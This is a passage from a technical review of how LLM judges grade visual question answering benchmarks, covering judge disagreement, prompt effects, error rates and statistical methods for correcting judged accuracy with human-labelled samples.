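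| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.62% | 60.00% | +9.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.90% | 46.97% | +1.07 |

Qwen3-VL-8B is first under the Qwen judge and third under the LLaMA judge. The Qwen judge does not seem to favour its own family, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost more under it than any other VLM did. The top three may simply be too close to rank. They are within 2 points of each other under either judge, while the two judges' scores for the same VLM differ by 1.07 to 9.38 points.

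The paper seems to mix the two judges. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 50.62% in the main results but 60.00% on the full video in an appendix experiment on how to sample video frames. The appendix table doesn't name a judge, but 60.00% equals the LLaMA judge's score. A reader who compared the two numbers might conclude that the experiment had found a better setup.

### One model with two prompts

A judge's prompt can matter as much as its model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade the same responses with two prompts. The responses were explanations of 30 UK traffic signs, many partly covered, from four systems that also ran on GPT-4o. With one prompt, GPT-4o scored accuracy, completeness and relevance from 0 to 10, and a script combined these into an overall score. With the other, it judged only whether the explanation was semantically equivalent to the reference,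 yes or no.

Out of 4,680 evaluations, 373 scored above 7 on the first prompt but got a "no" on the second, while only 28 scored below 5 but got a "yes". The difference is partly due to the cutoffs, which leave out every response that scored between 5 and 7. With a single cutoff at 7, the published rates imply that about 140 responses scored 7 or below but got a "yes". The yes/no prompt is still stricter, with an accuracy of about 20.3%, compared with 25.2% if a score above 7 counted as correct.

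The two prompts also disagreed about which system was best:

| System | Average score (0 to 10) | Share judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Free step-by-step reasoning | 5.33 | 23.4% |
| Direct answer | 4.94 | 22.1% |
| Reasoning in three fixed stages | 4.72 | 27.9% |
| Several agents in sequence | 3.41 | 7.8% |

The third system has the third-best average score but the highest rate of equivalent answers. Both rankings may be right, because the prompts measure different things. A response can earn several points for describing a sign's general meaning but omit the condition that makes the rule specific. For one sign, the yes/no judge rejected a response that tells drivers to reduce speed and proceed with caution, whereas the reference tells them to slow down enough to be able to stop immediately.

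Noe, the first author, graded 49 responses without seeing the judges' scores. These grades correlated well with the 0-to-10 scores (0.81). The yes/no judge agreed with Noe on only 32 of the 49 responses, and in all 17 disagreements it rejected a response that Noe had accepted. The yes/no prompt was therefore probably too strict for measuring ordinary VQA accuracy. But the sample deliberately included 12 responses on which the yes/no prompt was stricter than the 0-to-10 prompt, so the 65% agreement is lower than it would be on a random sample.

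### What to record so that others can repeat a score

Others can repeat a judged score only if they can reconstruct the judge, which takes more than a model name such as "GPT-3.5". Wu asked researchers to name the exact version, and some later papers do, such as *LLaVA-MLB* (2025), which specifies GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125. For an open model, the report should also name the build, including any compression. Ishraq and colleagues published the scores from both builds and committed to doing so before running either, so they could not pick the higher score afterwards.

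Researchers should publish the judge's full prompt and the rule that converts its output into a score. They should also state which answers the judge receives, because a benchmark that accepts exact matches first, or gives empty answers 0, can produce a different accuracy from one that sends every answer to the same judge.

The judge's settings include the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, and limits on input and output length. Ishraq and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and allowed up to 256 output tokens. They ran the full build with room for 1,024 tokens of text, but had to raise this to 2,560 for a system whose longest answer was 1,844 tokens.

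A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even when its settings are identical. When Ishraq and colleagues ran the same build twice on 802 unchanged answers, three verdicts differed. Rerunning a judge can change scores nearly as much as replacing it. *GraphVerse* (2026), which grades how VLMs reason about graphs rather than whether their final answers are right, reran its GPT-5.1 judge and found changes of −0.5 to +0.2 points. Replacing that judge with Gemini 3 Flash changed the scores by −0.4 to +0.7 points. Without the rerun, all of the second change would have looked like a difference between the two models. Some of the gap between judges in Jiang and colleagues' comparison may also be variation over time, since most of GPT-6-Astra's verdicts came from earlier runs.

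Saving every verdict avoids the problem for answers that the judge has already graded. Ishraq and colleagues reproduced one of their scores exactly from stored verdicts. But a new VLM's answers still need grading, and if the old judge is no longer available, someone has to regrade the earlier VLMs' answers with a new one. That is possible only if those answers are public. The answers of the 14 systems already on the *VISTAQA* leaderboard are not, so Ishraq and colleagues could not regrade them with the compressed build that produced their own headline score. The difference between builds is too small to change first place here. Under the original paper's settings, their system scored 54.65 with the compressed build and 54.43 with the full one, while the best earlier system scored 45.53.

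## How reliable judges are on short answers in controlled tests

Replacing one judge with another shows how much a score can change, but not which judge is right. To find that out, researchers need answers whose correct verdicts they already know. Most tests with such answers use text questions, but they are still relevant to VQA because a text-only judge does the same job in both settings.

### Sixty judges on the same 600 answers

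In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Laurène Vaugrante and Thilo Hagendorff had 60 judges grade the same 600 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. They left out questions with images or answer options.

The 60 judges were every combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction. The short prompt added detail and four worked examples, and the long one had grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

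The labels used to score the judges came mostly from the judges themselves. All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The majority verdict became the label for these answers. The researchers labeled the remaining 47, which they call ambiguous, by hand. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts, and the counts of false accepts and false rejects are calculated from the published error totals.

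| Prompt | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, 124 near-unanimous | Accuracy, 47 ambiguous | False accepts | False rejects | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 98.1% | 61.8% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 97.7% | 65.0% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 93.6% | 66.3% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

With every prompt, the judges were right about 96% to 97% of the time overall but only 62% to 66% of the time on the ambiguous answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

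Both figures depend on how the researchers made the labels. Every judge counts as right on the 429 unanimous answers, so a mistake that all 60 shared would go unnoticed. If six of the majority labels were wrong, the average accuracy would be about a point lower. The ambiguous answers are by definition the ones on which the judges disagreed, so some judges had to be wrong about each of them.

### Why longer prompts made judges stricter but not more accurate

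Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, so it can fall because the judge accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more correct ones. Between the base and long prompts, false accepts fell by 81, while false rejects rose by 150, from 76 to 226. If false rejects had stayed at 76, leniency would have fallen only to about 77% instead of 52.4%, so most of the drop came from the judge rejecting more correct answers.

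About 125 of the 150 additional false rejects were on the near-unanimous answers. The wording of the long prompt may explain them. Under that prompt, the judge must check the reasoning even after the final answer has matched the reference, and must fail the whole response for one critical error, so a response that reaches the right answer through a flawed derivation would fail. On the ambiguous answers, where most errors were false accepts, the extra strictness helped a little.

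The long prompt still gave the most accurate total. Applying the accuracy identity to the counts in the table shows that the base prompt overstated Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 2.1 points, the short prompt by 1.5 and the long prompt by only 0.2, because the long prompt's false accepts and false rejects nearly cancelled out. The long prompt may suit a researcher who needs only the average, but the short one is better for studying individual mistakes.

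The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 94.1% accurate, and 97.2% of its errors were false accepts. GPT-5.6 Terra was 95.6% accurate, and 41.1% of its errors were false accepts. These figures imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash would overstate the accuracy of the 600 answers by about 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra would understate it by about 0.8. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from another Google model, but the test can't distinguish this from general leniency because one model wrote all the answers. Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy (96.4% against 96.5%).

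The study tested rating scales on a different task, in which judges rated how positive or toxic sentences were. For toxicity, ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 differed from people's by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the other three scales. The choice of scale matters for judges that give graded scores, such as those using the 0-to-10 prompt for traffic signs, but not for those that only answer "correct" or "incorrect".

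### A checklist test and what a reliability statistic can hide

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided the labelling problem by constructing the answers. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten points, and Zhu built 210 short answers by including some points and omitting others. Zhu replaced about two thirds of the omitted points with sentences on the same topic that made different claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each point.

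The judge returned readable verdicts for 180 answers, and 85 of the 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. In nearly all the errors, the judge credited a missing point. It credited 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so the average answer scored 0.46 points out of ten too high. One answer about refrigerators never mentioned an expansion valve, but the judge gave it the point for the valve, perhaps because another sentence mentioned expansion.

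Finding these errors requires labels, which many teams don't have. Some therefore use statistics from educational testing that need only the judge's own verdicts. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist rank the answers consistently:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) ÷ s²)

K is the number of points, p is the share of answers credited with a given point, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The sum runs over all the points.

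KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the true labels, which contain no errors, so a value this low doesn't show that the judge is unreliable. The formula has no term for the judge, and its result depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with the same 4.72% error rate, depending on that spread. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also varied more, KR-20 stayed at about 0.45.

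The statistic also doesn't show where the errors are. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and three of the 13 questions accounted for 46. A benchmark designer with labels could find those lines and rewrite them.

The 30 unreadable outputs could matter more than the grading errors. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were 92.8% accurate on the 180 answers it graded. If a script counted unreadable outputs as fails, accuracy over all 210 would be 85.2%. The judge would probably make more errors on real answers, because the test answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word, which made them easier to grade.

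### Eight judges and the effect of answer length

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, with two other models for comparison. Three of their four datasets involve choosing the better of two responses, so they provide little evidence about grading against a reference answer. Judge's Verdict is the closest to short-answer grading, with 200 technical answers that people graded on three levels.

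| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (pairs) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (single answers) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

On Judge's Verdict, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest. The best judge scored only 68.0%, but its kappa with the human grades was 0.620, compared with 0.562 for people. On PandaLM, the best judge had a higher kappa, 0.753, but people reached 0.920. A kappa of 0.62 can therefore be as good as the labels allow, even though 0.75 leaves room for improvement on a clearer task.

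To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues padded responses in LLMBar with a fixed piece of harmless, generic text. Their measure of bias toward padding was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges were much less influenced by the extra words, but still showed some bias.

Length seems to matter less when a judge grades one answer at a time against explicit criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges gave longer answers to the same question higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because those answers covered more of the criteria. But one model's answers were about 520 characters long and another's about 230, and the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875.

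*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which tested judges without references, also found that longer outputs are not consistently harder to judge. In VQA, the MemLens judge was too lenient toward both wordy answers and answers of one to three words, so shortening answers would not necessarily make them easier to grade.

### TriviaQA in 2024

The best-known early test of judges on short answers is by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. They had nine LLMs answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers, and compared eleven LLM judges and two string rules with human graders. People found the task easy. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three graders each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. (Scott's pi is a close relative of Cohen's kappa.)

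The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, reached a pi (agreement with people, corrected for chance) of 0.87 to 0.88, but their scores differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers gave scores more than 10 points away from the human scores. Substring match had a pi of 0.64 but ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99.

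Thakur and colleagues sorted 900 outputs from one weak model by type of error to see which wrong answers the judges missed. They illustrate each type with a reply to a question asking for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Type of error | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
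| Too many entities | James I added to the five | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | only four names | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The judges caught nearly every wrong name but accepted most under-specified answers. Many people would also accept "Edward", so part of this leniency reflects disagreement about how much detail the question requires. The figures for answers with too many or too few names are less certain because those errors were rare.

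Some judges also made errors that no person would. Llama 2 70B accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to many trivia questions, and several judges sometimes rejected a response that was identical to a reference answer. Hybrid scoring prevents these false rejections. Longer instructions slightly helped the best judges but made the weaker ones agree less with people.

### How current judges compare

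Newer judges are much better at following the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this with short factual questions from four datasets and answers written as full sentences. It gave 13 judges the original references, then replaced each reference with a wrong one, such as an unrelated person's name in a question about a goalkeeper. A judge that follows its instructions should then accept an answer that matches the replacement.

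When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with randomly chosen ones, Llama 3.3 70B's judging accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% and GPT-4o's from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because they rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Larger models were not reliably better, but reasoning before the verdict helped. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the science questions fell by 49.3 points without reasoning and by 13.8 points with it.

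Judges' agreement with people has not risen as clearly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, compared GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge with three graduate annotators. The judge and the annotators agreed on 90.1% to 93.4% of responses, depending on the model that wrote them, with kappas of 0.815 to 0.877. The judge scored all four models slightly higher than the annotators did, by 1.44 points on average, but ranked them in the same order.

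In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, gpt-oss-120b agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list elements (kappa 0.793) and was slightly stricter than they were. This kappa is lower than the 0.87 to 0.88 that the best judges reached in a 2024 test, but that test used a different agreement statistic and a different task, with simple trivia questions on which people almost always agreed.

### What carries over to image questions

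Judges' ability to compare a response with a reference, which these tests measure, seems to carry over well to image questions. In *VISTAQA*, people graded 250 responses to such questions, about half of them correct. Against these grades, the paper's text-only judge, Qwen2.5-14B, had a kappa of 0.840 and GPT-5.4 had 0.864, both within the range of the text-only tests. Exact match had a kappa of 0 because it accepted none of the correct answers.

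*VisionThink* (2025), which trains VLMs with a judge's verdicts as feedback, reports that text-only models judged more accurately than VLMs. A check of 1,000 of its judge's verdicts found no errors, a far lower error rate than in any other audit here, possibly because the answers were easy to judge.

Judges' tendency to override the reference should be less of a problem in VQA. A judge's training may favour a different answer about the largest city in Ohio, but it gives the judge no information about the colour of a car in a photograph it can't see. The problem could return when a picture contradicts general knowledge, such as a map with a deliberate mistake.

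Vague answers could be harder to grade in VQA than in text-only question answering, where a judge can use background knowledge of the subject when an answer is unclear.

### How ambiguous answers determine a judge's accuracy

In the October 2026 study, the 47 ambiguous answers were 7.8% of the total but produced 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. On the other 553 answers, the judges were right 99.2% of the time. A judge's accuracy on a whole test is therefore a weighted average:

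accuracy = a × A + (1 − a) × B

where a is the share of ambiguous answers, A is the judge's accuracy on them (64.4% here) and B is its accuracy on the rest (99.2%). With a at 7.8%, the result is the 96.5% that the study reports. If 2% of the answers had been ambiguous, the same judges would have been 98.5% accurate, and with 25% they would have been 90.5% accurate.

Results from other tests fit this pattern. In the October study, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate judge, at 97.9%, but it agreed with people on only 92.8% of the elements in *ListQA*. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, pairs of judges agreed on 97.5% to 98.7% of short answers in Kiswahili but on only 92.8% to 96.4% in English.

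In *CulturalRiddles*, judges' agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 on Swahili riddles to 0.98 on Belarusian and Catalan ones. People also disagreed with each other more often on the answers that divided the judges, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the answers themselves and would remain even with a better judge.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B vote five times on each LLMBar pair, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its errors. Different models do disagree on ambiguous answers. In the October study, switching only the model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on these answers, compared with 4.1% of all verdicts. But as Feng and colleagues point out, averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, such as rejecting a correct answer that the references omit.

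Ambiguous answers also raise the measured accuracy of the model being tested, because most judges accept them. The October judges made about 785 false accepts and 219 false rejects on these answers, so their acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points too high. Ambiguous answers make up 7.8% of the test, so this adds about 1.6 points to measured accuracy. If they made up 25%, it would add about 5 points.

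Under hybrid scoring, a larger share of the answers the judge sees are ambiguous, because exact matches, which are among the easiest to grade, never reach it. If exact match had settled 300 of the 600 answers in the October study, all from the unanimous group, the judges would have made the same 1,267 errors in half as many verdicts, and their accuracy would have been 93.0% instead of 96.5%.

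## Correcting a judged accuracy with a human-labelled sample

Researchers can correct the score from a judge that is too strict or too lenient if they know how often it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. They estimate these error rates by having people grade a sample of the same answers, then use the rates and the judge's score to estimate the true accuracy.

### The formula

Let p be a model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers make up p of the total and wrong ones 1 − p, so the measured accuracy is

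m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

This is the accuracy identity with the errors written as rates: the false accepts are f × (1 − p) and the false rejects are (1 − s) × p. Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the judge that graded answers about fire-safety law, s was 0.85, f was 0.032 and m was 0.621. The formula gives (0.621 − 0.032) ÷ (0.85 − 0.032) = 0.589 ÷ 0.818 = 0.72, which is the accuracy the human graders found. The two accuracies had to match because s and f came from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that nobody has labelled. If the judge had the same error rates on another model and accepted 50% of its answers, that model's true accuracy would be about 57%.

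Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Lee and colleagues also point out that the same judge can overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. The switch happens at a true accuracy of f ÷ (f + 1 − s), where false accepts and false rejects balance. This is 17.6% for the fire-safety judge and 75% for a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

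Under hybrid scoring, the correction applies only to the answers that reach the judge. If M is the share of exact matches and a is the judge's acceptance rate on the rest, the corrected accuracy is M + (1 − M) × (a − f) ÷ (s − f). This assumes that every exact match is correct and that s and f were estimated on answers that reached the judge.

### Gaps between two models

If the judge has the same s and f for models A and B, subtracting one measured accuracy from the other removes f from the equation:

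measured gap = (s − f) × true gap

With the fire-safety judge, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to about 8.2. Dividing the measured gap by 0.818 restores it.

If a judge has the same error rates on every model and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (s > f), the raw scores already rank the models correctly, apart from chance. A correction can change the ranking only if these rates differ between models, and then each model needs its own s and f.

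### When the error rates differ

Suppose a terse model is right 60% of the time and a wordy one 57%. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. Like the MemLens judge, it is lenient toward wordy answers, so it accepts 15% of the wordy model's wrong answers but only 3% of the terse model's.

| | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answers accepted | 57.0% | 54.2% |
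| Wrong answers accepted | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| Corrected with the terse model's rates | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Corrected with its own rates | 60.0% | 57.0% |

The wordy model appears to be 2.4 points ahead of the terse model when it is actually 3 points behind. Correcting both scores with the terse model's rates increases this false lead to 2.6 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice text benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer or the answer key, and accepted 69.9% of Gemma's responses and 82.6% of Qwen's. This reversal came from s, not f. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

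Correcting both models' accuracies with Qwen's rates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen. Correcting each with its own rates gave a gap of about zero, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The interval is so wide because the correction divides by s − f, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and this magnifies sampling error.

This judge was far weaker than a typical VQA judge, which can compare each answer with a reference. For VisualNeedle's grading, s − f was about 0.94, so a reversal this large is unlikely in VQA. But Fiedler also found a misleading result where the rates looked similar. On the mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and the difference in s − f between them was not statistically significant. Using Qwen's rates for both put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

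VisualNeedle's published audit lets us test the correction on image questions. Over all six runs, s is 0.996 and f is 0.061. In five runs, the automatic score was 3.0 to 4.7 points too high, and correcting it with these rates brings it within 1.1 points of the human-labelled accuracy. In the sixth, the automatic score was exactly right, and the correction makes it 2.8 points too low. The test favours the correction because the rates come from the same runs that they correct.

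The rates also vary with the type of question. If the fixed rules in MemLens are right, its judge accepted about 15% of wrong answers on the order of events but only 2% of wrong counts. A single f for the whole benchmark gives the right total only if the labelled sample has the same mix of questions and wrong answers as the benchmark.

Rates estimated from very few labels can give an impossible corrected accuracy, which is negative whenever m is below f. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether LLMs recommend items that are missing from a catalogue, had only three labelled examples of missing items on one dataset, and three of that dataset's four corrected rates were negative.

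### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the damage from scarce labels by estimating p, s and f together and keeping s and f within plausible bounds. They estimate how often a model fails, but the method works the same way for accuracy:

1. People and the judge both grade a small random sample. This gives four counts: a correct answers that the judge accepted, b correct ones that it rejected, c wrong ones that it accepted and d wrong ones that it rejected.
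2. The judge alone grades a much larger set, which gives A accepted and R rejected answers.
3. For any trial values of p, s and f, a program calculates how probable these six counts would be.
4. The small sample also sets a lower and an upper bound for s and for f. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals, which contain the rate with a probability of 75%, given the labels and no prior preference for any value.
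5. The program searches for the values of p, s and f that make the counts most probable without leaving the bounds.

The quantity it maximises is the logarithm of that probability:

a·log(p·s) + b·log(p·(1 − s)) + c·log((1 − p)·f) + d·log((1 − p)·(1 − f)) + A·log(m) + R·log(1 − m)

where m is again s × p + f × (1 − p). The bounds tighten as labels accumulate. If the judge accepted 17 of 20 correct answers, s must lie between about 0.72 and 0.91. If it accepted 170 of 200, the range is about 0.82 to 0.88.

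Shen and colleagues tested the method on the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and on the share of unsafe responses from a chatbot. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't use bounds. A version that first sorts answers into three groups by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to 23% for the classifier and over 30% for the chatbot. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so a 9% reduction in the latter makes the typical error about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller.

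Most of the benefit comes from having the judge's verdicts at all. In a simulation with p = 0.5, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation was 5.8 points with 25 human labels and 3.1 points with 100. It would have been 10 and 5 points with the human labels alone.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for VQA. If the bounds exclude the judge's real rates, the estimate stays biased however many answers the judge grades. The method also does badly when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, because a small labelled sample contains hardly any of the rarer kind. With a failure rate of 1%, 100 labels and an excellent judge (s = 0.99, f = 0.01), the typical error was still 7.7 points.

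### Prediction-powered inference and evalstats

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate s and f. It uses the human labels to measure how far the judge's average is off:

1. The judge grades all the answers.
2. People grade a random sample of them.
3. A program takes the human accuracy on the sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's accuracy on all the answers and on the sample:

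estimate = human accuracy on the sample + λ × (judged accuracy on all − judged accuracy on the sample)

The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1. The program sets it to the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Suppose the fire-safety judge accepts 62.1% of several thousand answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 63% and human labellers accept 73%. The sample seems to contain slightly more easy answers than the full set, so the human figure is probably a little high. For this judge the best λ is about 0.7, and the corrected accuracy estimate is 73 + 0.7 × (62.1 − 63) = 72.4%.

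In Fiedler's biology comparison, a refined version called PPI++ was the only approach that ranked the better model first, but it overstated the lead as 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ also needs human labels for every model it compares. Fiedler shows that reusing one model's labels for another turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula, which likewise depends on the judge having equal error rates across models.

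*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that applies this correction to averages, intervals and nine common significance tests. In about 3.7 million simulated comparisons between conditions that did not truly differ, the corrected tests had a false-positive rate close to the intended 5%, even when the judge had several biases at once. The same tests run on raw judge scores often gave false positives.

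### Why high agreement does not certify a judge

In Arawjo's simulations, a judge that grades answers as correct or incorrect could lead to a false finding about 37% of the time even when it agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81. Many papers would call that agreement "almost perfect". Higher kappa lowered the risk but did not remove it. For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99.

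A significance test on raw verdicts treats them as human labels, so grading more answers can make a judge's bias look like a real difference between models. Suppose two models are equally accurate, at around 50%, and the judge favours one by 3 points. With 100 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the bias would usually not be statistically significant. With 5,000, the standard error is 1 point, and the bias looks like a highly significant difference in accuracy.

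Arawjo also demonstrates the problem on 860 real essays by English learners on four topics. Six LLM judges graded every essay, and their average grade agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), with one topic 0.17 points below another on the five-point scale. The difference was not significant in the human grades for all 860 essays (p = 0.47) or in the corrected test (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the labelled sample 300 times, the corrected analysis produced a false finding for 3.7% of the samples. These are long texts graded on a rating scale, but the same risk applies to VQA when a judge is more lenient toward one model's style.

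### How many human labels are needed

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, which in VQA means per model. evalstats reports no corrected statistics below 15. Thirty labels are enough for a valid test but not for a precise score. With the fire-safety judge, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way.

The number needed for a given precision depends on r², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

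r² = (s − f)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (m × (1 − m))

If the judge grades far more answers than people do, prediction-powered inference needs 1 − r² times as many labels as human grading alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs (1 − r²) ÷ r² times as many, so it saves labels only when r² is above 0.5. The table shows how many random labels each approach needs to estimate accuracy to within 5 points at 95% confidence.

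| Judge | r² | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualNeedle (s = 0.996, f = 0.061, p = 44%) | 0.87 | 379 | 59 | 51 |
| Fire-safety law (s = 0.85, f = 0.032, p = 72%) | 0.57 | 310 | 231 | 132 |
| A lenient judge (s = 0.9, f = 0.3, p = 50%) | 0.38 | 384 | 640 | 240 |

The VisualNeedle figures are too optimistic. A sample of 59 answers would contain only about two judging errors, too few to estimate the error rates. Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points with the lenient judge, but in their example the judge accepts 30% of the answers, which implies a true accuracy of zero. The interval is narrow partly because their method cuts off the part below zero.

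*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with direct human labelling for 56 pairs of a judge and a tested model. The formula needed fewer labels for six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with images. These judges saw no reference answers, and on MMMU-Pro even GPT-5.5 accepted 40.2% of the wrong answers. VQA judges with references usually do better, but these results are a reason to calculate r² from a pilot sample before paying for judge calls. Arawjo suggests using a judge when r² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2.

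Detecting small differences between models requires far more labels. Narrowing the margin of error from 5 points to 2 takes 6.25 times as many, or about 830 per model for the fire-safety judge with prediction-powered inference. Few VQA papers label that many answers, so a corrected score will rarely show which of two models a point apart is better.

### What to report beside the score

Fiedler and Arawjo both publish reporting checklists. Adapted to VQA, they suggest giving the following along with the judge's version, prompt and settings:

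- The raw judged accuracy and the corrected one, with the correction method and a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels.
- The judge's s and f for each model, with intervals and the number of correct and wrong answers behind them. If several models share one set of rates, the paper should give evidence that the rates are equal.
- How the researchers chose the labelled answers. The sample should be random within each model and include answers that exact match accepted, unless the paper corrects only the judged part of a hybrid score.
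- Who the human graders were, how often they agreed, and whether they saw the image. If they saw only the reference, the corrected score inherits every gap in the references.
- Whether anyone adjusted the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled answers. Arawjo advises using separate answers for that, because a prompt tuned on the labelled sample makes the judge look better than it is.

When s − f is small or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.
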